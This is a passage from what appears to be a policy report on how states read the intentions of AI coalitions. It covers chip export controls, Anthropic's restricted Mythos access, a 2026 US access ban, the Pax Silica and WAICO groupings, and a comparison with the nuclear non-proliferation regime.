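A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why some measures reassure outsiders and others do not. Suppose an outside government thinks a coalition is 50 per cent likely to be protective, meaning that it only wants to prevent catastrophes, and 50 per cent likely to want to dominate others. The coalition then refuses to sell the outsider advanced chips, which a protective coalition would do 80 per cent of the time and a dominating one 95 per cent of the time.

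By Bayes' rule, the outsider multiplies each starting belief by the probability of what it has just seen if that belief is true. That gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for a protective coalition and 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for a dominating one, a total of 0.875. The outsider's belief that the coalition is protective therefore falls from 50 per cent to about 46 per cent (0.40 ÷ 0.875).

Suppose instead that the coalition lets foreign inspectors examine its most advanced AI projects. A protective coalition might have a 0.6 probability of agreeing to this, since inspection is awkward and could leak secrets. A dominating coalition would have only a 0.1 probability of agreeing, because inspectors might discover its plans. The outsider's belief that the coalition is protective then rises to 86 per cent. The table also shows what happens if the coalition refuses inspection, and how a government that starts out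 more suspicious would react.

| What the coalition does | Probability if protective | Probability if dominating | Belief in "protective", starting from 50% | Belief in "protective", starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies chips | 0.8 | 0.95 | 46% | 17% |
| Accepts inspection | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% | 60% |
| Refuses inspection | 0.4 | 0.9 | 31% | 10% |

Denying chips to outside states barely changes their view of a coalition's intentions, because a defensive coalition and one seeking dominance would both probably do it. Officials' assurances that they only have safety in mind don't make the denial better evidence of goodwill. Accepting inspection changes that view a great deal, because a coalition seeking dominance would strongly object to it.

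Economists and political scientists call such an action a costly signal, but a high cost is not enough. The action must hurt a dominating coalition more than a protective one. A coalition could spend ten billion dollars on free AI services for poorer countries and prove very little, because a coalition bent on domination would spend the same amount to keep everyone calm until it was ready. Patell and Guest show that money spent in advance has this weakness. An aggressive state on its way to overwhelming power gains even more than a restrained one by avoiding a war in the meantime, so it will copy any gesture within its means.

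A dominating coalition might also accept inspection if it thought it could hide its worst projects. If it would accept inspectors with probability 0.5, their admission would raise the outsider's belief that the coalition is defensive from 50 per cent to only 55. Good inspection would therefore have to rule out secret data centres as well as examine the known ones, which is technically hard and much more intrusive.

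The right-hand column suggests that a single generous act is unlikely to win over the Global South. A government that starts at 20 per cent because it remembers Libya can see the same inspection as everyone else, reason correctly about it, and still think there is a 40 per cent chance that the coalition wants to dominate it. Such a government needs more evidence than one that started with less doubt.

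The calculation also leaves out how the coalition might change over time. Suppose the outsider is 86 per cent confident that the coalition is protective, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a protective coalition would turn dominating once it was far ahead, perhaps under a new president. Its confidence in lasting protection is then only about 60 per cent. Patell and Guest describe two reasons for such doubts. People in government change, and so do their aims, especially when they gain unprecedented power. And a penalty that restrains a country today, such as a ruined reputation, may not matter once that country no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

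As Jervis acknowledged, inspection cannot show what a future government will want, though it does relieve immediate fears and give some warning. A coalition may also act defensively on nerve agents while competing ruthlessly for market share. Most of the measures that governments actually have to judge look more like chip denial than inspection.

### Chip controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which the Commerce Department said was using them for advanced weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. But three weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Chinese officials had heard both statements, and Sullivan's aim has no obvious limit, unlike keeping chips out of weapons. China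 accused the United States of protecting its technological hegemony and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization that December.

Washington then extended the restrictions to countries that nobody had accused of wrongdoing. In October 2023 it required licences for chip exports to more than 40 other countries, because it feared that buyers there would pass the chips on to China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that covered nearly the whole world. Eighteen close partners could buy chips freely, countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none, and everyone else faced a cap on purchases.

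The capped group included India, Israel, Kenya, Singapore, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. One of those members was Poland, a NATO ally that had bought billions of dollars' worth of American weapons. Poland's government protested, and the European Commission said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and no threat to its security.

Jervis recounts that Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found a new region Britain had to guard to protect the approaches to India, and that these approaches kept moving farther from India. Each extension of the chip rules was likewise sensible, because it was meant to stop smuggling around the last one. But buyers in Warsaw or Nairobi saw only that the United States now claimed a say in how many chips they could have.

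The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. One of its complaints was that the rule would have demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status. Outside states had therefore either persuaded the administration that the rule was insulting or given it a useful argument for something it already wanted to do.

Controls on China loosened as well. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell a weaker model called the H20 to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to sales of the stronger H200 for 25 per cent. It is hard to convince outsiders that a chip could help bring about a catastrophe while taking a share of the revenue from its sale. Some will have concluded that the controls were always a bargaining tool.

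China distrusted even this concession. In July 2025, after Washington had signalled that H20 sales could resume, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a hidden means of tracking it or shutting it down. Nvidia said it did not. The suspicion suited Beijing, which wanted customers for its own chipmakers, but it also had some basis, since some American lawmakers had proposed tracking exported chips.

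### Project Glasswing

Glasswing had a more clearly defensive purpose. Through this programme, Anthropic shared its Mythos model with selected organizations so that they could repair their software. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) lists the model's first users as twelve named partners (mainly American technology companies and banks), more than 40 unnamed organizations, and US government agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute also had access and published its own evaluation.

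Almost everyone else had to rely on what these organizations chose to tell them. Chatham House reported fears that most governments and central banks would come to depend on American companies for their cybersecurity, and said that officials without access lacked the data they needed to prepare for an attack. Chatham House is in London and was writing about middle powers from a country that had access, so this is only indirect evidence of what a central bank in Nairobi thought, though the bank was probably at least as worried.

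Anthropic had a good reason to be selective. A model that can find unknown flaws in every major operating system would be very useful to criminals, and Anthropic said in June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other company had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, so the partners had a short head start. The company acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations would probably need such tools eventually.

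Anthropic's way of choosing partners favoured large countries. The company estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing this way is reasonable if the aim is to protect the most people with a scarce tool, but it means that the payment system of a country of five million would not come near the top of the list, even if an attack could ruin it.

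Access widened quickly. Anthropic offered the EU access after talks, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the world's financial regulators, was reportedly due to receive a briefing. Canada's government obtained access in early June, around the time Anthropic added about 150 organizations. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a version of its newer Mythos 5 model with more safeguards, to the general public. A coalition intent on keeping others weak would have been less likely to do this, but a company looking for customers would also have had reason to do it.

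Outsiders could also look at what the partners did with the flaws they found. A secret flaw can be used as a weapon, but publishing a fix ends that use everywhere at once. Disclosure is therefore close to a signal that a coalition seeking to dominate would lose a lot by sending. The signal is incomplete, because nobody outside can check whether an intelligence agency kept a few flaws for itself.

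The fact that a company runs the programme may not reassure outside states much. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players. The research found that Chinese military researchers regarded the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. In Anthropic's case this view would be only half right. The US government was using Mythos, but earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

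### The order of 12 June 2026

Less than two weeks after Canada gained access, Washington ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. The American government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable 5 to bypass its safeguards.

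The alleged trick shows how hard it is to separate attack from defence. According to Anthropic, the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow method, essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Security staff do this every day, but they have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and an attacker could stop once the flaw is found. Anthropic considered the results minor and said that other public models could produce them, but the government thought the risk serious enough to withdraw the model worldwide.

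*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not practically sort users by nationality on a shared cloud service, so it switched the models off for Americans as well as foreigners.

Reactions in allied countries focused more on dependence than on hostility. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, calling the decision a "massive wake-up call". Gomez had a commercial interest in saying so because he sells an alternative to American models. But others in Canada also saw the decision as a warning about relying on American technology, and some argued that middle powers needed guaranteed access to the best foreign models. Seeking such guarantees will move a country closer to Washington, whereas seeking independence will lead it to spend its money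 at home.

Outsiders noticed that Washington restored access to some American organizations first. In late June it allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Everyone else waited until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

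Anthropic promised to let US federal authorities test future models before release, and hoped this would be the start of a template for global coordination. A Canadian or Kenyan official might ask why a global template should start with one government judging models by its own interests. The obvious answer is that the companies are American and the US government has legal power over them.

The order was weak evidence that the United States wants to dominate its friends, but much better evidence that American supply is unreliable. A government seeking dominance would more likely have kept Canada and Germany supplied, so that they grew more dependent, than cut them off on a Friday evening with no explanation. Even if an outside government believes that a coalition means well, it can still decline to run its hospitals on AI systems the coalition may turn off.

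### The distillation advisory

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, reported by The Next Web, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The advisory supported the case for closing American models to Chinese developers, though it did not itself exclude anyone.

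Reuters reported in November that, in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard method. In the same report, an unnamed American official said that Washington regarded distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Both safety and commercial arguments support the advisory. If a Chinese company copies a powerful model's abilities without its safeguards, anyone who obtains the copy may be able to use it for things those safeguards would have blocked. If the company only brings a cheaper competitor to market, the harm is to American profits. An Indonesian company that builds on inexpensive Chinese models will notice that the advisory would help American sellers in either case. It may also know that Anthropic, in its paper on 2028, treated the spread of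 Chinese AI through the Global South as part of the outcome to avoid.

The American agencies could make the safety case more convincing by showing which dangerous abilities had passed from one model to another. That evidence would be sensitive, but without it an outsider sees only an action that either kind of coalition would take, as in the first row of the table. Despite the accusation, Trump and Xi still discussed joint guardrails for AI when they met in Shenzhen that autumn.

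### Does the entente start the race it hopes to win?

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the whole strategy defeats itself. In *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), he interpreted Amodei's advice that democracies should scale AI quickly as a plan to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. He argued that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety to stay ahead. In his view, researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whichever side finishes first will build something that neither can control.

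He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because the winner of an arms race at least ends up better off than the loser. On this view, neither joining the entente nor staying out of it protects a state.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race. They say the country must build superintelligence first so that nobody can use it against Americans. This argument assumes that states act mainly to survive and that they understand what the technology could do. If that is also true of China, Chinese leaders have as much reason to stop an American project as Americans have to finish it.

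Tegmark's argument is weakest on what caused the race. In July 2017, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That was five years before the main American chip controls and seven years before Amodei wrote about an entente, so the entente cannot have started the competition. It could still do harm by making the competition faster and more careless.

The usual reply is that restraint could let an autocracy take the lead. One reader of Tegmark's essay suggested that some people fear permanent authoritarian rule more than losing control of AI. Another asked what he would recommend if China clearly intended to build AGI as fast as possible, since the United States would then have to race or hope that China changed its mind. Tegmark answered that building a system nobody could control would be crazy, even for someone who thought tyranny much more likely than extinction. He added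 that Chinese leaders seemed, if anything, more worried about the danger than Western ones.

Evidence since then is mixed. China dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings as fearmongering in September 2026, but two months later *Qiushi* warned that AI might threaten human survival. Neither statement commits the Chinese government to halting any AI development.

The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Jervis, who explained how fear causes arms races, also warned against applying that explanation too widely. British leaders in the 1930s believed that mutual suspicion had helped to cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances, and their policy "helped destroy Europe".

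Most of the disagreement is about how likely people are to keep control of the first AGI. If that is very unlikely, it hardly matters who builds it first, and Tegmark is right. Amodei has the better argument if control is likely, because the character of the government in charge then matters enormously. Somebody who puts the odds in between might want the democracies to have a lead and use it to work on safety, although the lead may not last long enough for that if it makes the other side speed up.

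Tegmark's alternative is for the United States and China each to adopt safety standards that allow useful, controllable AI and prohibit AGI until somebody can show that it is safe. The two would then have an incentive to cooperate in "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit". This might well be safer than a race, but an outside state such as Kenya would still face rules it did not write, and it could no longer play one power off against the other.

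### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

The same fear could lead a state to threaten a rival's AI project directly. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a balance in which fear of sabotage holds every major power back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

A Chinese strategist might prefer mutual sabotage to an entente because China could then stop the United States from winning, rather than having to rely on American promises about how it would behave afterwards. *Superintelligence Strategy* also opposes a crash American programme to build superintelligence, partly on the grounds that rivals would not tolerate it.

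The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, however. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody is likely to miss. Here a rival would have to judge, from stolen or partial information, that somebody else's AI project was getting too close to something nobody has built before. The spying needed to make that judgment could look like preparation for the sabotage, a risk that seems to follow from the account of network intrusions in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*.

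Under a balance of sabotage, good security would also look suspicious. Protecting models from thieves is responsible, and supporters of AI safety have urged companies to do more of it. But the same protection removes a rival's only means of stopping the project, much as a missile shield would. A rival that saw the protection going up might decide to act while it still could. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at one end of the debate, among those who think it likely, and other scholars at the opposite end.

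A coalition could also claim that sabotage protects everyone's sovereignty, including that of the country it attacks. Metternich, Austria's foreign minister after the Napoleonic Wars, made a similar argument. According to Jervis, Metternich started from the principle that every state is sovereign in its internal affairs, but reasoned that a state that makes a dangerous mistake at home disturbs its neighbours and so interferes in *their* affairs. He concluded that the great powers had a duty to supervise the smaller ones, in the name of everybody's independence.

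Austria believed this because it was surrounded by strong neighbours and feared that revolution would spread. Britain, better protected by the sea, rejected the doctrine. A coalition's view of its right to intervene may also depend on how vulnerable it feels, and a rogue AI could reach even members protected by the sea.

Small states have the least to gain from such a balance. Chinese companies train AI in rented data centres in Southeast Asia, so the first target in a crisis might be one in Malaysia. The Malaysian government might not know what the tenant was running, and it would have no comparable threat to make in return.

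## Have states been willing to choose between the American and Chinese AI groupings?

Washington and Beijing have each begun inviting other governments to join an AI grouping, and in August 2026 American officials drafted a warning against belonging to both. By October, roughly 60 governments had joined at least one. Only Kazakhstan was known to have joined both, so nearly every government that joined appears to have chosen a side. But neither grouping has yet attached serious consequences to the choice, and countries' purchases often do not match the agreements they have signed.

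### What members sign up to

Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025, when Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed a short declaration in Washington. In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025), they agree to work together on every part of the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and the most advanced models. They also want to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. In return, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This wording does not guarantee access, so the United States could still refuse chips to a signatory without breaking a promise.

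The Pax Silica declaration does not mention democracy, AI systems escaping control, or terrorists misusing them. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, whose rulers do not face elections, joined in early 2026. Amodei's proposed entente would require its members to reject AI-powered repression at home, but Pax Silica has no such condition. It can therefore show whether states will join an American-led club for chips and minerals, but not whether they would accept a group of democracies as the world's protector against dangerous AI.

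A wider group of 35 governments signed a second text, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement, at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories favour light regulation and private investment, and plan to "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". Bahrain signed, as did Qatar and the Emirates, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. The foreign governments affirmed their "trusted partnership" with the United States while Washington's order of 12 June still barred their citizens from two Anthropic models.

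Three weeks later, on 16 July, 29 governments signed the agreement that created WAICO. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026) adds wider access to AI technology and services as an aim. The ministry's account mentions no duties for members and no bar on joining other groups.

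Russia, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia were among the founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia and ten African states. Brunei, Vietnam, Togo, Iran and Sudan signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

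| | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Statement | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 25, including Japan, India and the Emirates | 35, including Bahrain | 38, including Indonesia, Brazil and Russia |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Non-binding statement | International agreement that members ratify |
| What members undertake | To cooperate on supply chains and technology controls | To favour light regulation and joint investment | To promote cooperation on AI and its governance |
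| What members hope to get | Joint projects, investment and American technology | Data centres, computing power and research partnerships | Training, wider access to AI and a part in a new institution |

WAICO is the more formal of the two groupings, but it is not yet fully operating. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 founding members to do so. Governments that have signed but not ratified the agreement can still wait to see how the organization develops.

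### A letter telling 35 governments to choose

On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft as saying, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." According to the draft, signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment that a country could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

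Neither of the texts these governments had signed contains such a condition. Some of the 35 had signed only the looser statement, not the Pax Silica declaration. A government that had joined for the investment would learn afterwards that it had also given up the right to join another grouping.

The draft never names China. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the American research institute Brookings, points out that "duplicative initiatives" could also cover a joint AI project between Japan, South Korea and Europe that did not involve China. On that reading, the United States would be asking its allies to give up independent cooperation as well as cooperation with China.

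It is unclear whether Washington ever sent the letter. The draft had no date, Reuters could not establish when it would be sent, and the State Department refused to discuss leaked documents. More than three weeks later, Brookings was still calling it a draft. Beijing still responded to it in its August statement that countries may choose their own partners.

The evidence on whether the threat worked is mixed. Kazakhstan, its obvious target, was still in both groups on 22 October. But WAICO, which had grown from 29 signatories to 38 within weeks, had the same number in November as in August. The threat may have discouraged other countries from joining, or the most willing countries may have signed first.

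In November Washington concentrated on a smaller group. At a retreat on 15 November, the seven original members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they want to protect sensitive technology, including the knowledge and materials needed to make it, and infrastructure such as ports, power networks and communications systems. Five working groups would put this into practice in areas including supply chains, AI security and protected industrial hubs.

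Kazakhstan was not among the ten. Most other Pax Silica members were missing too, and Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden expected to sign within days, so Kazakhstan's absence is not clear evidence of a penalty for joining WAICO.

### Why Kazakhstan joined both

Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and its government hopes AI will become another export industry, but the country cannot make the technology itself. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, identifies the country's suppliers.

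Kazakhstan needs the United States mainly for chips. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200, and the first started late because officials had to wait for an American export licence. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the telecommunications company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data centre developer, for a complex at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. The plan calls for 100,000 processors and $10 billion of investment. Developers also built the two main Kazakh-language models on models published by the American company Meta.

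China supplies parts of several layers of Kazakhstan's AI, but the full extent of its role is harder to establish. It is also the country's neighbour and one of its two largest trading partners. WAICO gave Kazakhstan prestige and a founder's place in an organization that might one day write rules. At the Shanghai conference in July, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev stood at Xi's right for the group photograph and opened his speech in Mandarin. He said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

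If Washington decided that Kazakhstan had made the wrong choice, it could withhold export licences and leave expensive buildings at Ekibastuz empty. If Kazakhstan left WAICO, it would probably lose little technology, at least at first, but it would publicly embarrass Xi. Chinese officials could then slow Kazakh goods at the border, as they did with Lithuania's exports.

Expelling Kazakhstan from Pax Silica could also hurt the United States. Kazakhstan has significant reserves of minerals needed for advanced chips, and China has already restricted its own mineral exports during trade disputes. In November 2025 an American company agreed to develop two large Kazakh tungsten deposits. If expelled, Kazakhstan could sell more of its minerals to Chinese buyers, which would increase the dependence on China that Pax Silica is supposed to reduce.

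So far Kazakhstan has faced no visible penalty for hedging. On 2 October, seven weeks after Reuters published the draft letter, Firebird's Kazakh affiliate and two local companies signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. In November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova 2026) still described the country's ties to both sides as ongoing. But the initial agreement does not deliver any chips, and the harder test will come when Firebird needs American licences for most of the 100,000 processors, because Washington can then delay the project without expelling anyone.

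Few countries could copy this strategy. Laos, also a founding member of WAICO, does not have Kazakhstan's minerals or a $10 billion project that an American company wants to build.

### India, Indonesia and the rest of Southeast Asia

India has come closest to choosing. It signed the Pax Silica declaration in February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, and the San Francisco Declaration in November, and it has stayed out of WAICO. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Pax Silica was always more about AI than semiconductors, which is why India signed it at an AI summit. It also describes Pax Silica as the entry point for an American effort to sell the full range of US AI technology abroad.

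But India is weak evidence that pressure works, because its border clash with China and its ban on Chinese apps came years before Washington drafted any letter. India has not rejected all Chinese technology either. In January 2025 its technology minister said India would host models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Indian servers, so Indians could use them without sending data to China.

Indonesia, by contrast, has not joined Pax Silica, and its coordinating minister for economic affairs signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Indonesian companies still want American hardware. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, and that a Shanghai AI company was lined up to use them. Indonesia earned money in that deal from an American product and a Chinese customer, which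 it could not do if either side insisted on exclusivity.

Other ASEAN members have split between the two groupings. Singapore and the Philippines take part in Pax Silica, while Laos, Brunei and Vietnam joined Indonesia in WAICO. No ASEAN member belongs to both. Vietnam and Brunei have maritime disputes with China, and Vietnam has fought a war with it, so their membership in WAICO is poor evidence of loyalty to Beijing. They may have joined partly to stay on good terms with a difficult neighbour.

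The Philippine government has chosen the American grouping, but the choice is still disputed at home. It agreed to develop a large Pax Silica industrial hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. The site would cover roughly 3,000 football fields. By government estimates, it could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, according to Maxwell (2026) in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*.

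Protesters gathered outside the American embassy in Manila in August. By November, tens of thousands of people were demonstrating against the hub, and more than 70 organizations had formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica. Maxwell, citing the New York Times, writes that farmers, students and activists feared for local water and electricity supplies, and that the project could displace hundreds of indigenous Ayta people.

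These objections are mostly about land and water, and people in rich countries raise them against data centres too. San Francisco paused new data centres in October, a month before the ten governments signed their declaration there. But because the project carries Pax Silica's name, a local dispute can more easily become one about foreign control. The Philippine government's consent is legally enough, but Ayta families who might lose their homes could still say that nobody asked them, which is the same complaint that outside states make against a coalition.

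### Signatures compared with purchases

Signing a non-binding declaration is weak evidence that a state has chosen a side, because a government that only wants to keep Washington friendly can sign as easily as a committed ally. Decisions about chips, models and money are better evidence because they require a state to give something up and are harder to reverse.

Governments use both American and Chinese AI models much more than the agreements they sign suggest. In November 2025, less than three weeks before Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, its national AI programme released a Southeast Asian language model built on Qwen, from China's Alibaba. Earlier versions had used American models. Kazakhstan, a founder of WAICO, still relies on Meta's models for its own language. In both cases, engineers picked a model that suited their work and that they could download.

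American chips are much harder to replace than American models. Brookings notes that Chinese models close to the best available can be obtained at very low cost, but Japan, South Korea and Europe still depend on American processors. An American demand to choose would therefore be most effective for hardware, where Washington can block a shipment by refusing an export licence. It would have much less effect on models already running on a university's own computers in Singapore or Delhi.

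Neither grouping has provided much money yet. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. A separate project to verify cargo, starting in Panama, offered up to $50 million, but its public listing showed total funding of zero. The $10 billion planned for Ekibastuz is forty times the announced fund, and American developers were negotiating it before anyone knew whether Kazakhstan would join WAICO.

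WAICO has delivered even less, since it was still preparing to become fully operational in November. A government that turned it down would lose the status of founding member, some goodwill in Beijing, and perhaps later training for its officials. Until one of the groupings has something substantial to withhold, membership will reflect diplomatic courtesy more than which side a country would take in a crisis.

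### Could middle powers avoid choosing?

Brookings argues that countries such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU should jointly build enough AI capacity to keep a choice, an approach it calls "modular sovereignty". The countries would pool what requires scale, such as large training runs and computing power, but each would control how it used the results. They would continue to work inside Pax Silica where their interests matched Washington's.

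The paper recommends focusing on robotics and industrial AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, rather than trying to match American or Chinese companies at general-purpose models. Buyers in these areas may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Governments would make binding promises to buy from one another, so that companies would have customers and banks would have a reason to lend. Japan has already started Noetra, a project to build models for robots and factories, with investment from 44 companies and organizations.

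Noetra also shows the limits of this independence. Its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so an American licence decision could still delay it. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips and keeping openly available models as a fallback, but concedes these steps would not close the gap in the most advanced computing.

Europe would also struggle to pay for a serious effort, which would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the plausible European and national sources could supply tens of billions. In July 2026 the European Commission offered up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven large AI data centres. Five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment that year, much of it on AI. European governments also compete over who will host the computers and whose companies will benefit. At first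 they could not agree even on joining Pax Silica, because France opposed it.

Washington might punish the attempt by attaching conditions to chip licences or using its security relationships to discourage participation. According to the paper, retaliation would also hurt American companies, because they depend on European chipmaking machines and on Japanese and Korean materials and memory. But these countries rely on the United States for defence too, and none of them could easily defy its threats.

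The plan would also help only some of the states outside a coalition. Japan's factories have useful data and Korea makes memory chips, so each country has something to trade. Kenya would benefit from having another group of suppliers compete for its business, but it would still be a customer.

### The case for making members choose

Supporters of exclusivity can argue that if Pax Silica's members coordinate export controls, they will discuss which companies they suspect and which gaps smugglers use. A member that also belonged to a Chinese-led organization might pass some of this on, or enforce the controls less strictly to keep Beijing happy. Washington could address part of that risk by limiting sensitive work to a smaller group, and the ten-member San Francisco Declaration may be a step in that direction.

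The best evidence that a demand to choose can work comes from the United Arab Emirates and predates Pax Silica. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, used equipment from China's Huawei and held shares in Chinese technology firms. American officials worried that advanced technology would leak to China through G42. In December 2023 its chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides, and it later sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and in November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to it.

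G42 knew what it had to give up and roughly what it would get, whereas the 35 governments in the draft letter would have received a demand without a comparable offer. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the grouping as the best placed of its kind, but acknowledges critics who find it unfocused and ask why it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Excluding an ally on the United States' own border makes it awkward to tell Kazakhstan that loyalty brings access.

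Supporters can take some encouragement from the membership lists, since almost no Pax Silica member had joined WAICO even before the letter leaked. But this also means the letter risked annoying every other recipient to solve a problem with one known case. More than a hundred of the 193 members of the United Nations had joined neither group by the autumn, even counting the European Commission's signature for every EU country. Some of them may be refusing to choose. Others may not have received an invitation worth answering, and a firmer rule against joining both groups would not give them a reason to join either.

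## What happened when earlier exclusive security regimes met the states they left out?

Pax Silica and WAICO are too new to show how governments behave after years outside a powerful group, but arrangements on nuclear weapons, arms shipments, influenza viruses and illicit money have longer records. In each, a few states wrote rules or ran a system that affected many others, some of which objected that this violated their sovereignty. The objecting states sometimes complied anyway and sometimes forced a change.

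### The nuclear treaty and the exception for India

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two classes. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. All other members give up the right to build them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

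The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and submitted identical drafts to the Geneva disarmament committee in August 1967. The committee's non-aligned members won some changes, including an article on disarmament, but could not remove the treaty's division between nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states.

India sat on the committee that negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to sign it. Indian governments objected that the treaty let only some countries have nuclear weapons, which Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, called "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. India also had a more practical reason to refuse, since China had defeated it in a war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later.

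In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries responded by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear sales. The group is an obvious model for the computing-power suppliers' group that Zelikow and his colleagues proposed. From 1992 the nuclear group's members required every buyer of reactors or fuel, except the five recognized nuclear powers, to open all its nuclear sites to international inspectors, which India refused to do.

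The embargo hurt India, whose power reactors ran well below capacity for lack of uranium, but it did not change Indian policy. India built its own reactors and tested more weapons in 1998. The United States then sought India as a partner, partly to balance China, and pressed the other suppliers to make an exception.

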